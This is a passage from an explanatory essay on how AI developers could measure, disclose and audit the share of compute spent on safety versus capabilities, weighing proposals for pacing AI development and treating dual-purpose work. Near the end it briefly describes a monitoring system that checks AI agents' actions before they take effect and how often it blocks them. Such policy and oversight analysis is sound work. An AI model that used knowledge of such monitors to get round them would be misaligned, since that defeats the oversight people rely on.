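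Anthropic did not report a dollar figure for the 6 percent, but an investor could estimate one from the filing. Research took more than half of the $8.9 billion compute bill, so at least $4.45 billion, and 6 percent of that is $267 million. This may be the right order of magnitude, but the week in July falls outside the half-year that the bill covers, and the filing may define research differently. A share of chip-hours also differs from a share of dollars if some teams use cheaper chips than others.

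In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic presents the measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparisons between companies would need a uniform method and independent verification. It expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate a slowdown. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor such figures and report incidents.

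### Disclosures that outsiders could verify

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, wants companies to disclose their compute use regularly rather than once. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how much compute goes to uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports, ideally with government support. The group's aim is "pacing", its term for delaying when developers build AI of a given level of capability.

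A pacing rule could, for example, cap AI research at 10 percent of a company's compute. Nobody could enforce that cap without knowing how the company uses its compute. Lifland argues that other kinds of rules need the same information. If companies had to get approval before large training runs, for instance, an inspector would have to confirm that no chips were running an unapproved one. Lifland also thinks that delaying training runs is not enough, because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime and progress could come in a sudden burst when the runs resumed. Lifland has medium confidence in the overall case.

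Under the disclosure system Dean and Larsen describe, a company would keep a database of all its computing jobs, listing each job's chip-hours, chip type, time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the database would also hold the code and data. The company would convert hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. A mix of AI and human reviewers would then classify each job, and the company would estimate how much of its compute was idle.

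Converting chips to a common unit also raises a small allocation problem. Suppose safety researchers use 1,000 hours on old chips and everyone else uses 1,000 hours on new ones. If a new chip counts as two old ones, safety's share is 33 percent, and if it counts as three, the share is 25 percent. Either ratio could be accurate, because a new chip may be twice as fast on one kind of job and three times as fast on another. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use so that readers can at least redo the calculation.

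They illustrate the result with an example of a company that is not slowing down.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The third row covers another activity with two purposes. If a company answers a customer's question and later trains a model on the conversation, the same chip-hour has both served the customer and helped to improve capability. Dean and Larsen count the whole hour as capabilities, as they do with research that benefits both capability and safety, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent. In a companion illustration of a company that is slowing down, capabilities work takes 20 percent and serving customers takes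 51 percent.

Non-capabilities research is 4 of the 68 points of research in the table, or 5.9 percent, which is very close to Anthropic's figure. But the table is only an illustration, and the same breakdown yields several other percentages that a company might publish as its safety share.

| What counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research | All compute | 4% |
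| Non-capabilities research | All research | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capabilities research and misuse classifiers | All research and misuse classifiers | 11.1% |
| Non-capabilities research, plus a quarter of capabilities research that also benefits safety | All research | 29.4% |

The quarter in the last row is invented, but it shows that the treatment of dual-purpose work can matter more than everything else in the table. Even the first row may overstate safety, because research that doesn't improve capability isn't necessarily about safety. For example, a team might redesign the buttons in a chat application.

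Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a disclosure every two weeks, which would reduce the effect of an unrepresentative week. Each would explain the method, estimate the error rate, and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to appear. Only non-capabilities projects need to be sampled, because a project already counted as capabilities cannot make the company's capabilities total too low.

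The proposal also attaches consequences to misreporting. At first a company would include the disclosures in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Later the disclosures would move to financial statements or to a regulation with penalties. Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong incentives to mislead. That is small enough to detect a fall in capabilities work from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. But if the 6 percent is a share of all compute, a doubling of non-capabilities research from 4 percent to 8 percent would fall within the error.

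### What counts as capabilities

A rule of this kind depends on how it defines capabilities, and Dean and Larsen do so in slightly different ways. They define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, but non-capabilities research as research with "minimal" effects on them. An experiment that raised a coding score by a tenth of a point would meet both definitions. They think the exact definition matters little, as long as no work outside the capabilities category produces large gains in capability.

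In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that meets three conditions. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, and should still do so if companies adjust or redescribe their work in response. The definition should also be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how it classifies an activity, even when they disagree about how useful the activity is.

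Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities, passes all three. They prefer a narrower definition for two reasons. A company that has used up its allowance for capabilities could still spend its remaining compute on making models safer. It could also keep serving customers, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. But if experts found the narrower definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development and counting both as capabilities.

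They think the boundary around work that improves capability is too fuzzy to define exactly, so they decide in advance which mistakes to prefer. They would much rather count useless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so a company and its auditor would not spend weeks arguing about a job that took ten chip-hours.

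None of the three conditions concerns what safety costs. A definition could meet all three and still count a project as capabilities work even if its staff cared only about safety. That is not a flaw in a rule meant to slow AI development, but it makes the figures less useful for other purposes.

### What an auditor can check

A classification can be wrong in a way that Thomas's allocations could not. When Westover and Sheffield write about false positives, they assume there is a fact about whether an activity speeds up AI progress. An auditor can investigate by reading a job's code and data, or by having the company train small models with and without the change. If a company classified a project as non-capabilities and an experiment showed that the project made the next model much better at programming, the classification would be mistaken. No experiment could show that $45 million was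 the wrong share of a joint cost.

The auditor also needs less information under Dean and Larsen's rule. Classifying a dual-purpose job requires knowing only whether it improved capability, whereas dividing it requires knowing how much of it was for each purpose. Borderline cases can still be difficult, and results from small models may not hold for large ones, but more evidence can help.

The answer also depends on what the company treats as one activity. The $100 million example run in the discussion of marginal costs consisted of $80 million of shared training, $5 million specific to safety and $15 million specific to capability. The table shows how four rules would classify it.

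| Rule | Safety | Both | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that improves capability is capability, with the run as one job | $0 | | $100 million |
| The same rule, with each part of the run as a separate job | $5 million | | $95 million |
| Anything that improves safety is safety, with the run as one job | $100 million | | $0 |
| A separate category for work that serves both, with each part as a separate job | $5 million | $80 million | $15 million |

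An auditor could confirm any row of the table using the log and some tests of the model. The second and fourth rows are correct only if the safety-specific training did not improve capability. If it also made the model better at understanding its users, the $5 million would move to capability under the second rule and to the middle column under the fourth.

All four rows can be correct at once, which is a clear sign that none of them is "the cost of safety." The $5 million comes closest, but it leaves out any contribution the shared training made to the model's safety.

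The rules can still be useful. Thomas conceded that an allocation could be useful for some specific purposes, and a cap on capabilities compute is a purpose of that kind. If the companies and the regulator agree on the definition beforehand, they can use it to settle whether a company has exceeded its allowance.

### Whether dual-purpose work should count as capabilities

For someone who wants to slow AI development, the main reason to count dual-purpose work as capabilities work is that it speeds up that development. A chip-hour that makes a model better at programming brings more capable AI closer, even if it also makes the model more honest.

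A law requiring companies to devote a minimum share of research compute to safety can do less to slow capability development if it counts dual-purpose work as safety. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, 6 for safety and 94 for capability, and a new law raises safety's minimum to 20. If safety work does nothing for capability, the compute advancing capability falls from 94 units to 80, or by about 15 percent. But suppose the law counts dual-purpose work as safety, and each unit of safety work advances capability half as much as a unit of capability work. Then the compute advancing capability falls from the equivalent of 97 units to 90, or by only about 7 percent. If safety work advanced capability as much as capability work did, the law would not slow development at all.

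That result is a failure only if the purpose of the law was to slow development. A regulator that wanted safer models would still get 20 units of safety work instead of 6, and might be pleased that the law reduced capability so little. So a fixed share may work well as a minimum for safety effort but badly as a way to slow development. If the law counted only work that does not improve capability, it would slow development more, but the extra 14 units might go to less useful safety research.

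The charity rule suggests a second reason for counting dual-purpose work as capabilities. Developers like to be known for safety, as charities like to be known for low fundraising costs. If dual-purpose work goes in the less flattering category by default, neither can get credit merely by how they describe it. The comparison is imperfect, because a charity can escape the default by passing the three tests, whereas a developer under Dean and Larsen's rule gets no safety credit for dual-purpose work however good its evidence. Also, a developer selling shares may be happy to report heavy spending on capabilities.

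The most serious objection to the rule is that if regulators, investors or journalists reward developers for reporting more safety spending, managers will have a reason to keep safety research away from the main model, where it might do the most good. Suppose one developer spends $5 million on better training data that makes its main model both more honest and more useful. Another spends $5 million on a separate study of honesty that never affects a model anyone uses. Under the rule, the first developer reports nothing for safety and the second reports $5 million.

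A cap on capabilities compute would add to this pressure. Every chip-hour of dual-purpose work would use up part of the allowance, so a developer would have to give up some capability-only work to do it. If the dual-purpose work added less capability per hour, a developer in a close race might drop it first. Safety-only work would remain unrestricted, as Westover and Sheffield want, but it may not be a good substitute for dual-purpose work. OpenAI improved the alignment of GPT-6 Astra partly by changing its main training, and an auditor could easily find that such changes also improved capability.

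The rule could also cover work that most people would call safety. To prevent harm, Anthropic runs a system that checks its AI agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 the company analyzed more than a billion of the system's decisions and found that it had blocked about 0.002 percent of the actions, according to IT之家. But a company that trusts its monitor may also let its agents do more research with less supervision, which would speed up progress. Under a strict reading of "any positive effect," the monitor's compute could count as capabilities, even though few people who want to slow AI development would want companies to do less monitoring.

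Over-counting capabilities therefore makes sense for a cap, which would fail if it missed a large capabilities project. It makes much less sense for judging how seriously a developer takes safety, because a low safety figure could mean either that the developer did little safety work or that it built safety into everything it trained.

Publishing dual-purpose work as its own category, as in the last row of the table of rules, would let someone enforcing a cap add the middle column to capability, and let someone interested in safety see how much work had a safety benefit. But auditors would have to decide two things instead of one, whether work improves capability and whether it improves safety, and the second is harder to decide. Developers have many established tests of capability, while the tests of safety cover only some of what people mean by the word. Almost any improvement to a model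 could be said to make it safer in some way. If an auditor accepted that teaching a model to write fewer software bugs was safety work, much of the $15 million of capability-specific training would move to the middle column as well.
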